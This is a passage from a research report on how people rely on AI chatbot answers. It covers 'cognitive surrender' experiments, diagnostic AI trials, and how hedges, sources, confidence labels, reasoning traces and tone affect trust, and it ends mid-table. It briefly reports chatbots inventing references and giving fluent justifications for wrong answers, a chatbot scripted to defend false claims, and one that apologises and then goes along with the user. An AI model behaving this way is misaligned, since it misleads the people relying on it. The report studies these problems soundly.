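The time limit in Study 2 (485 people) made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they separated right advice from wrong. In Study 3 (450 people), some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others and followed right advice slightly more. Since the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. This group still solved only 45.5%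 of the puzzles on which the assistant was set to give wrong advice, compared with 64.2% of those they did without it.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does the sums while the person decides what to calculate and what to do with the result. In cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it without noticing.

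Suppose a woman is choosing between two phone contracts. If she has a chatbot add up the monthly fees over two years, and then decides whether the cheaper contract has enough data, she has offloaded some arithmetic. If she asks which contract is better and signs the one it recommends, she may have surrendered the choice. But a friend watching her sign couldn't tell whether she had, because she might have read the chatbot's reasons, compared them with her own needs and agreed.

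Shaw and Nave looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant and got wrong advice, and counted following that advice as surrender. Across the three studies, people followed it in 73.2% of cases. In 19.7% they rejected it and solved the puzzle, which the researchers counted as offloading, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. This classification depends only on the final answer, so someone who thought hard, made the usual mistake and then found that the assistant agreed would count as having surrendered.

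There were probably many such people, because the wrong advice was always the tempting mistake and people without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Unlike participants in Schemmer and colleagues' two-answer scheme, nobody answered before seeing the advice, so we can't tell from the follow rates who changed their mind.

Comparing results with the group that had no assistant gives a better estimate of the harm. In Study 1, accuracy fell by 14.3 points on puzzles with wrong advice, although people consulted the assistant on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant had no effect on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it (14.3 / 0.528). Wrong advice would then have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in roughly a quarter of those cases. That is a serious effect, but much smaller than a follow rate of 80% suggests.

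In both of the first two studies, people who reported more trust in AI consulted the assistant more and followed its wrong advice more often. When Shaw and Nave pooled all the data, people who enjoy effortful thinking ("need for cognition") and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted wrong advice better. These two results varied between studies, and in Study 2 neither trait reliably predicted whether people followed the advice once they had asked for it.

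The result for trust is also harder to interpret than it looks, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Those who had relied on the assistant and believed it had helped may have reported more trust for that reason, so trust could be partly a result of that reliance as well as a cause.

About a third of the participants in Study 2 used the assistant once or never. They performed about as well as people without an assistant, so they avoided the harm from its wrong advice but also missed the benefit of its right advice.

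### When following the AI is reasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that when participants declined less often, they couldn't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool wasn't reliable. But the participants didn't know that. The researchers never showed them the model's name, and nothing in the task would have revealed its track record. Whether it is reasonable to take advice depends on what a person can know about the adviser. For example, it is reasonable for a tourist to follow a policeman's directions, even if the policeman turns out to be new in town.

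People who use chatbots have mostly dealt with models that are right more often than Step 3.5 Flash was here. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to three leading models. By the paper's answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three, for a total of 13 out of 18, or 72%. All three failed on Monica's vehicle in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The unpaid participants in Study 2 who had the AI were 76% confident on average. Six questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion from how close these percentages are, but a participant who imagined she was consulting one of these models would not have been badly overconfident.

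This assumption would also justify answering when money was at stake. A person who thinks the AI is 76% likely to be right should answer, because she expects to gain about 5 cents on each question. If her memory of the uniform is as vague as most people's would be, she may even be right to disregard it. So although people declined to answer less often and were less accurate, neither change is enough to show that they were careless.

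The effect of payment is better evidence of carelessness. If people had consulted the AI because they thought it more accurate than themselves, a reward for accuracy should have made them consult it at least as often. Paid participants consulted it less and got more questions right, although the advice was the same. So at least some of the unpaid participants probably followed the AI because it was easy, and had doubts or memories they could have used. Shaw and Nave's payment result can't support the same conclusion, because their paid participants also got feedback after every puzzle, and learning that an assistant has just been wrong is a good reason to doubt it.

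Participants in Shaw and Nave's study could have checked the assistant's answers against the puzzles themselves, as with the bat and the ball, though this takes some effort. People who accept a wrong answer to such a puzzle have either not tried to check it or not managed to. But people with access to the assistant, which was right on about half the puzzles, solved about 51% overall, compared with 46% for people without it. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy.

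Their figures even allow a rough estimate of how good an assistant has to be. If p is the share of puzzles on which it gives right advice, and people use it as they did in Study 1, their average accuracy will be

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1 - p)$$

This equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone when p is about 0.36. An assistant that was right more often than that would improve people's results on these puzzles, and one that was right 90% of the time would raise their average accuracy to about 67%. The estimate assumes that people would treat a good assistant as they treated this one, so it may be too low or too high. They might consult a good assistant more and gain more from it, or they might stop thinking about its answers and miss even more of its errors.

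The experiments are weak evidence of how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use, since that depends on how often they are wrong, but much better evidence of what happens when a chatbot does err. People shown wrong answers mostly didn't notice, gave those answers as their own and felt surer than people who had no AI. This fits the finding of Steyvers and colleagues that people are hardly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether an AI that was usually right would make people just as much less likely to decline to answer. Their questions also covered only one kind of subject, and they didn't record whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere.

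### Rejecting right answers

Writers on chatbots have focused more on over-reliance, but people also do worse when they ignore good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people solved 71% of the puzzles on which the assistant gave the right answer. They would have solved all of them by consulting it and copying its answer. When they did consult it, they rejected the right answer only 7.3% of the time, so most of their errors on these puzzles came from not asking rather than from rejecting its answer.

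People often discount advice from other people too. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people make an estimate, hear an adviser's and can then revise their own. People typically move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's estimate, though moving further would make them more accurate. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment likewise mostly kept their first answer when the AI disagreed.

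Ibrahim and colleagues list reasons why people reject correct answers from machines. Users may overestimate their own ability, be unable to see how the system reached its answer, or feel uncomfortable with automation in general. They may also have seen the system make mistakes. "Algorithm aversion" is psychologists' term for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when its advice is better than one's own judgement.

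After two wrong instructions, the man with the coffee machine may well ignore a third one that is right. Under-reliance, like over-reliance, can be reasonable, and he has good evidence that the chatbot knows little about his machine. But he would be wrong to also stop believing it about, say, converting pints to litres, where its record is probably excellent.

Studies have found both too little reliance on AI and too much. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one in which people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though they were far more accurate than their own. It cites another in which people researching consumer products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where the tool was often wrong.

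One possible explanation is that people defend an answer they already have and accept one when they have none. In the studies of advice and of hotel reviews, participants had already committed to an answer. In the film experiments, most people had little information to judge by, and chatbot users often ask because they don't know the answer. Shaw and Nave's puzzles don't fit this explanation very well, though. The right advice contradicted the answer most people think of first, but people who asked for it still followed it more than two-thirds of the time in every group. It may matter that they hadn't written down their first thought, or that the advice came with an explanation they could follow.

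### Doctors and diagnosis

Doctors usually have their own opinion, and several trials have compared doctors who use a chatbot with the chatbot alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half also had a language model. Their answers earned credit for the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps.

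Doctors' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, yet the doctors who had access to it gained almost nothing.

The scores don't establish that the doctors rejected the chatbot's advice. A doctor who asks only about one symptom, or for a list of side effects, may never see the correct diagnosis the chatbot would have given for the whole case. Telling doctors to trust the chatbot more would not necessarily help in such cases.

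A later trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, addressed this problem by giving the AI a fixed role. Its 70 clinicians used a system in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently. The AI then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on both views.

| Who made the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians with traditional resources | 75% |
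| Clinicians with the AI, clinician's assessment first | 82% |
| Clinicians with the AI, AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both groups with the AI did clearly better than the clinicians without it, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The two trials used different cases and systems, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the second suggests that much of the loss in the first came from how the doctors used the model, and that a better procedure can recover some of it. Clinicians who gave their own assessment first scored slightly but not significantly lower, as one would expect if people defend their first answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also concludes from earlier trials that doctors may benefit more when they have training in AI or the AI is part of a collaborative procedure.

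Doctors can also accept wrong answers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly or hardly sensitive to a medicine. In fact, the medicine worked equally well for all of them. The physicians saw the result of each treatment and so could have discovered the error, but they had trouble learning from evidence that contradicted the AI. Medical expertise evidently doesn't protect people from over-relying on an AI, even when they have the evidence needed to correct it.

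People lose more by ignoring an AI as it improves. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual cases from a Boston emergency department. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which worked through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

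These figures set bounds on what a doctor could lose by ignoring such a system or by always following it. Suppose that in 100 of the very hard cases the system is right on 83 and a doctor with references is right on 36. A doctor who always kept her own diagnosis would miss at least 47 that the system got right, which is the difference between the two scores. If she always adopted the system's diagnosis instead, she would give up at most 17 correct ones of her own, because the system makes only 17 errors. For the emergency cases, the corresponding numbers are at least 33 and at most 20.

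The study doesn't measure how often doctors would reject the system's diagnosis, because none of the doctors in the comparison is described as having seen it. The doctors also worked alone, without the specialist colleagues a hospital doctor might ask. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), notes that the journal's cases are rare and complex and don't reflect routine practice. Microsoft plans a study in a Boston hospital in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. To measure under-reliance, researchers would also have to show doctors the system's diagnosis and record whether they change their own.

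## The cues people use to judge an answer

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. They treat hesitant wording, reasons, links or a friendly tone as cues, or signs that the answer is right or wrong. They learned most of these cues from dealing with other people, and a cue that helps them judge a repairman may not help them judge a chatbot.

A cue is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the reverse, and people respond to it. If people respond to a cue that is equally common with both, it can still change how much they trust answers in general, as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

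### Hedged wording

When a neighbour says, "I'm not sure, but I think it's the left-hand button," her listener learns that she doesn't clearly remember which button it is. She also protects herself, since people will blame her less for a wrong answer if she said she was unsure. Her hedge is useful if she hedges more when she knows less. Liu and Cohan found that a chatbot's hedges carry a little information of this kind, though mainly about whether the model would give the same answer again.

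*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges that carried no information about whether an answer was right. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. In one group, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". All participants could search the web.

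| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(People in the last group never saw the AI's answers, so 58.4% is how often they happened to reach the same one.)

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference to agreement or accuracy. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment doesn't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

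Although the hedges were placed at random, they made people more accurate, probably because they prompted people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Someone with no way of checking would probably have gained nothing from the hedges.

The hedges may also have made people warier of the whole system. The first-person group did nearly as well on unhedged answers (73.6% correct) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and was less inclined to use the system again than people who saw no hedges. Most participants who were asked about the hedges they saw thought the system had been unable to answer the question. A few suspected other reasons, and one thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

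### Explanations and contradictions

Asking a repairman why he recommends something is a reasonable test of whether he knows what he's talking about, because if he doesn't, he will often get stuck or contradict himself. But a language model rarely gets stuck. To prepare material for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a fluent paragraph every time.

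The questions were about surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half the people answered each question correctly. In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with the help of an AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

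| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. For the questions chosen, people usually found the wrong answer more plausible, so the useful comparison is between rows.

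Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not significant. Explanations also made people less curious. Without an explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask follow-up questions on 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, the figure was 28% for both.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, or roughly half. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, which may have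 been easier to doubt for other reasons.

### Sources

Someone who says "it's on page 12 of the manual" has probably looked, because it would be easy to find out if she were wrong. A chatbot can give a reference that doesn't exist or doesn't support its answer, and it loses nothing if the user finds out.

The sources in the experiment with Theta came from the AI search engine Perplexity. The researchers found that all were real and relevant and that most of the information in them was accurate. Under these conditions, sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones.

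This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still accepted its answer in 63% of cases. They answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests.

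Bad references may lead people to trust an answer they shouldn't. Li and Aral, in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), randomly gave people AI search results with valid references, with invented or broken ones, or with none. People trusted the results more when they had references, even incorrect or invented ones, according to a summary of the experiment in *Just Checking* (2025). References therefore seem to help people judge an answer when the references are real and somebody reads them, but otherwise they only make the answer more convincing.

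### Confidence labels

People soon stop believing a friend who is always certain and often wrong. Chatbot users may not know how often the chatbot has been wrong, so they have to take a label such as "high confidence" more or less at face value.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested the effects of such labels when they are right and when they are misleading. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was scripted and was right on 10 puzzles. On eight puzzles the labels were helpful, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. The labels were reversed on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Nobody told the participants how the labels were assigned.

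Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated". In this report's terms, those labels had perfect discrimination (an AUROC of 1) and the reversed labels had an AUROC of 0, so the comparison is between the best and worst possible labels.

People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with the helpful labels, but by only 2 points with the reversed labels. People followed wrong advice more readily when it was labelled as confident, but low confidence in right advice affected them even more. An index of how often people rejected right advice rose from 0.54 with helpful labels to 6.29 with reversed ones. A value above 1 means that people rejected right advice more often than they accepted it.

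The size of the difference is uncertain. The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the difference may come from how hard the puzzles were. The difference also depends on how many puzzles in each set came with correct advice, since wrong advice can hardly improve anyone's answer. But the direction is convincing, because people had little other information and the labels were easy to follow.

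Chatbots' real confidence scores lie between these extremes, and the percentages that models give are often poor guides to whether an answer is correct. A confidence label can also discourage people from checking an answer. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

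The same project included an experiment in which 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with different kinds of confidence indicator, with sources, or with neither. The indicators had small effects on what people thought of the chatbot, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. In the interviews, people had expected to react strongly to a confident mistake. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Only eight people were interviewed, and they were imagining the situation, so the experiment is the better guide to how people react.

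### Displayed reasoning

Teachers ask pupils to show their working because a mistake in an early step usually makes the final answer wrong. Many recent models also produce working, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace reads like a person thinking aloud, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

A mistake in a reasoning trace is also weaker evidence of a wrong answer than a mistake in a pupil's working. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analysed traces step by step and found that most of the errors played no part in deriving the final answer. Often the model had tried a wrong approach and then abandoned it. A reader who notices a mistake may therefore reject a correct answer.

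Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people judge answers they can't work out for themselves. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

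| Answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Case for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not they are right. They also conclude that only the case for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this contrast. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw the case for and against.

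Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, too few to settle the matter. Differences of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, and that includes every difference from the first row except the full trace's effect on right answers, which is only just larger. Giving the case for and against an answer remains a promising idea, because the researchers deliberately included reasons for doubt only in this kind of explanation.

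When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer to be right 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer to be right only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Most of the answers that followed unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the full traces, and a tidy summary could hide that warning.

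Full reasoning traces are hard to use. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) who looked for errors in the traces complained that they were too long and repetitive, and had trouble following the model when it corrected itself. Some gave up on judging the reasoning from the text alone and searched the web.

People may like well-organised reasoning more than it helps them judge an answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they more often saw errors in correct reasoning, and they sometimes reported high trust with little willingness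 to check.

### Conversational tone

A friendly manner is a reasonable sign of good intentions. A neighbour who chats over the fence probably doesn't want to mislead people she has to face again next week. Her manner is much weaker evidence that she knows anything about coffee machines. A chatbot's friendliness comes from its training and design, and it isn't a sign of knowledge either.

Freire and colleagues use the word "anthropomimesis" for the deliberate addition of human-like cues to a machine, such as a name, a voice, emotional language or the word "I". They distinguish it from anthropomorphism, which is the human qualities people read into the machine. They argue that language is an especially strong cue because people are used to treating it as expressing somebody's beliefs and feelings. But the word "I" may not make a system seem much more human by itself. In the 2024 experiment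 on hedges, people rated the system that used "I'm not sure" as no more human-like than the one that didn't hedge.

A whole conversational style has more effect. In the experiment, people found false health information, such as the claim about ginger and cancer, more credible when it came from a chattier chatbot. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar say that people trusted this chatbot more because its style weakened the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Other research describes an opposite shortcut, in which people assume that a computer is more objective than a person.

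Doubt was the correct response to the chatbot's claim that ginger works better than chemotherapy. But the assumption that a program can't detect emotions was a poor reason for doubt, because it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. When the style of the answer weakened that assumption, many people apparently had no better reason to doubt the claim.

The experiment also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and a third group could choose whether to click it. McVerry reports that nearly half of those given the choice checked. The icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Those who chose to click may already have been suspicious. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether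 the button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or makes them doubt every answer.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people four health texts in Polish, two true and two false, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false text claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. People generally found the true texts more credible, but they found the false ones more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an article.

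The chat format therefore made people worse at telling true from false. The forum had a similar effect, so the cause may be the conversational form rather than the belief that the text came from an AI. Four texts are too few to be sure, especially since there is limited evidence for one of the true ones, about soaking the feet in warm water to bring down a fever.

Two other experiments had similar results. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, people only watched or listened to another person's exchange, but a conversational presentation still seemed more credible to them because it gave them a stronger sense that someone was there. In *The Decision to Verify*, a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers.

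### Which cues improve discrimination

The experiments on hedges, explanations, sources and traces recorded right and wrong answers separately, so their results can be compared. The first two columns of figures in the table below give the percentage-point change in how often people accepted right and wrong answers when the cue was present. Hedged answers are compared with unhedged answers in the same group.

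The last two columns estimate what each cue would do to people's overall accuracy if the AI were right on 50% or 90% of questions. If R and W are the changes for right and wrong answers, and p is the share of questions the AI gets right, the change in accuracy is

$$p\,R - (1 - p)\,W$$

| Cue | Right answers accepted (R) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
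| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, but", at random | −3.0 | −8.4 | +2.7 | −1.9 |
| "It's not clear, but", at random | −11.7 | −15.2 | +1.8 | −9.0 |
| Explanation | +11.0 | +4.6 | +3.2 | +9.4 |
| Good sources | +6.2 | −10.0 | +8.1 | +6.6 |
| Full reasoning trace | +14.6 | −0.2 | +7.4 | +13.2 |
| Case for and against | +7.3 | −7.3 | +7.3 | +7.3 |

These are rough estimates. The experiments used different questions and people, some of the changes could be due to chance, and users might treat a more accurate AI differently.

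The evidence for improved discrimination is strongest for good sources, which led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones in a fairly large experiment. Giving the case for and against an answer did the same in a much smaller one. Full traces may also help, but mostly by persuading people to accept right answers, and the evidence for this is thin. Explanations and random hedges mainly raised or lowered trust overall. Conversational tone isn't in the table because the experiments on it measured credibility or trust in other ways. It raised trust in false answers and, in the one comparison with true answers, weakened discrimination.

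A cue that changes trust in right and wrong answers alike can still be useful if trust was too low or too high. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy more than sources would, because accepting the AI's answers is usually the right thing to do. But people who received a wrong answer would be more likely to believe it. Random hedges would protect some of those people while leading others to reject right answers. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers would prevent many of those mistaken rejections, and people would probably heed them, as they heeded the helpful labels in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles.

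## When people check an answer

Checking every answer would take more time than it saves. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take her dog on a ferry, and the reply is yes. If the reply is wrong, she will lose her crossing and a night in a hotel, together worth £200. She could phone the ferry company first. The call would take 15 minutes, which she values at £5, and would catch a wrong reply 80% of the time, since the person who answers may not know the rule either.

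Checking pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the check. If the chatbot gets 10% of such questions wrong, the call saves her £16 on average (0.10 × 0.8 × £200), so she should phone. If it gets 2% wrong, the call saves only £3.20, and she should go straight to the port. She breaks even at an error rate of about 3.1%.

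A reasonable user will therefore check less as chatbots improve, and the remaining errors will get past her:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Average saving from a check | Does checking pay? | Errors that get through, per 100 answers | Average cost per answer, including losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | £16.00 | Yes | 2 | £9 |
| 5% | £8.00 | Yes | 1 | £7 |
| 3% | £4.80 | No | 3 | £6 |
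| 2% | £3.20 | No | 2 | £4 |

The woman is better off with each improvement, but the number of errors that get through jumps from one to three when she stops phoning. A chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time therefore misleads her more often than one that is wrong 10% of the time. Once she has stopped, she also learns less about how often the chatbot is wrong. And if she passes its answers on to friends with dogs, her calculation leaves out their losses.

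She could do better by checking only the answers most likely to be wrong. Say the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and she doubts a fifth of its answers, which contain half of its errors. She should check the answers she doubts, which are wrong 5% of the time, but not the rest, which are wrong 1.25% of the time. Most people can't sort answers nearly this well, judging by how poorly Steyvers and colleagues' participants told right answers from wrong ones.

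### How often people check

Most people say they check chatbot answers at least sometimes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. One participant came close to the formula above and was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when their own knowledge helped less, and when the answer seemed less logical. Others checked only answers that seemed strange or wrong, which is a poor way to catch plausible errors.

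Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations, together with the user's next message. When an answer made a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, 28.7% of replies asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its labels in a sample of checks and disputes.

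This figure isn't directly comparable with the survey, because people can look something up without telling the chatbot. The man with the coffee machine would count as disputing an answer when he typed that it did not work, but he checked the answer by pressing the buttons.

Few of the answers made checking easy. Biswas and Lin found references to research, reports, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of them, but a written-out web address in only 1.33%. The saved records may be missing some links that users saw.

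### Who checks, and whether it helps

In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with an answer from a warm or neutral chatbot, which was wrong half the time. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most people either visited at least one ordinary website for all six questions (82 people) or never visited any (63 people). People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, and the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to whether they checked. Those who trusted chatbots more used fewer outside sources. People turned to ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. That is sensible in principle, but their sense of difficulty was a poor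 guide, since it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

The researchers conclude that checking depends mainly on the person. But every question was trivia worth the same 10p, so no question had higher stakes that would give people a reason to check more. The same participants might well check differently when asking about a medicine than when asking about forests.

People who consulted other AI sources, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, were more accurate, but people who consulted ordinary websites were not. The researchers suggest that checking with other AI tools could be a good strategy, but their data give little support for this. People who used more AI sources overall did better, yet a given person did no better on the questions where they used more of them. Those who used AI sources did so on about three of the six questions on average, which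 is enough variation for a sizeable benefit to show. Their advantage probably came from something else about them. When the chatbot was wrong, neither AI sources nor websites detectably improved accuracy.

The researchers attribute the failure of web search to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees. Participants saw the chatbot's answer first and seem to have accepted a single matching page as confirmation. The choice of wrong answers must also have mattered, because the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from each question's search results. When it wrongly named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil, a participant could find a Wikipedia list that gave the same answer. Searching would probably help more when a question has one authoritative source, such as a coffee machine's manual.

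The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier models got wrong, but current models could answer most of them, so they wrote new ones on which sources conflict. If the errors of better models are generally of this kind, checks will reveal a smaller share of them. If the woman's phone call revealed only 40% of errors instead of 80%, it would be worth making only when the chatbot was wrong more than 6.25% of the time.

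Checking an answer can also do harm, which the formula leaves out. *The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

### Trust and checking

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found almost no correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting (0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). This does not support the assumption, often made by designers, that people check less because they trust more. Two thirds of participants said they double-check, and just over a third said they generally trust the answers. Pyae compares checking to proofreading, which careful people do routinely rather than because they suspect a mistake.

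This seems to contradict the tracked behaviour in *The Decision to Verify*, where higher trust went with less outside checking. The survey is weaker evidence of what people do. It measured trust and checking with one question each, and most participants were young students, many of them in computing or engineering. The result also changed when Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item. The correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, which would fit a weak version of the usual assumption.

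The two results may also differ because "double-check" can mean different things. In the tracked experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more sent it more messages and consulted fewer other sources. If some survey participants counted a follow-up question to the chatbot as double-checking, these two tendencies could have cancelled each other out.

Even if the true correlation between trust and checking were zero, trust could still affect checking. A bookkeeper who uses a chatbot every day may trust it because it is usually right, and check its answers because a mistake in the accounts would be expensive. If she trusted it more, she might check less.

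Pyae's participants also described what made them doubt an answer, most often mathematical errors and invented references. One found it "a bit suspicious when the chatbot starts apologizing when I complain" and then goes along with the user. This participant took the apology as a reason to doubt the next answer too.

### Signs of over-reliance during a task

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tried to detect over-reliance while people were still working. Their 77 participants ranked items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it when challenged. They measured over-reliance by how many of the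 chatbot's errors ended up in people's work or, for the rankings, by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

Software recorded every click, scroll, keypress and paste, then grouped similar stretches of activity. Five patterns stood out:

| Task | More over-reliance | Less over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
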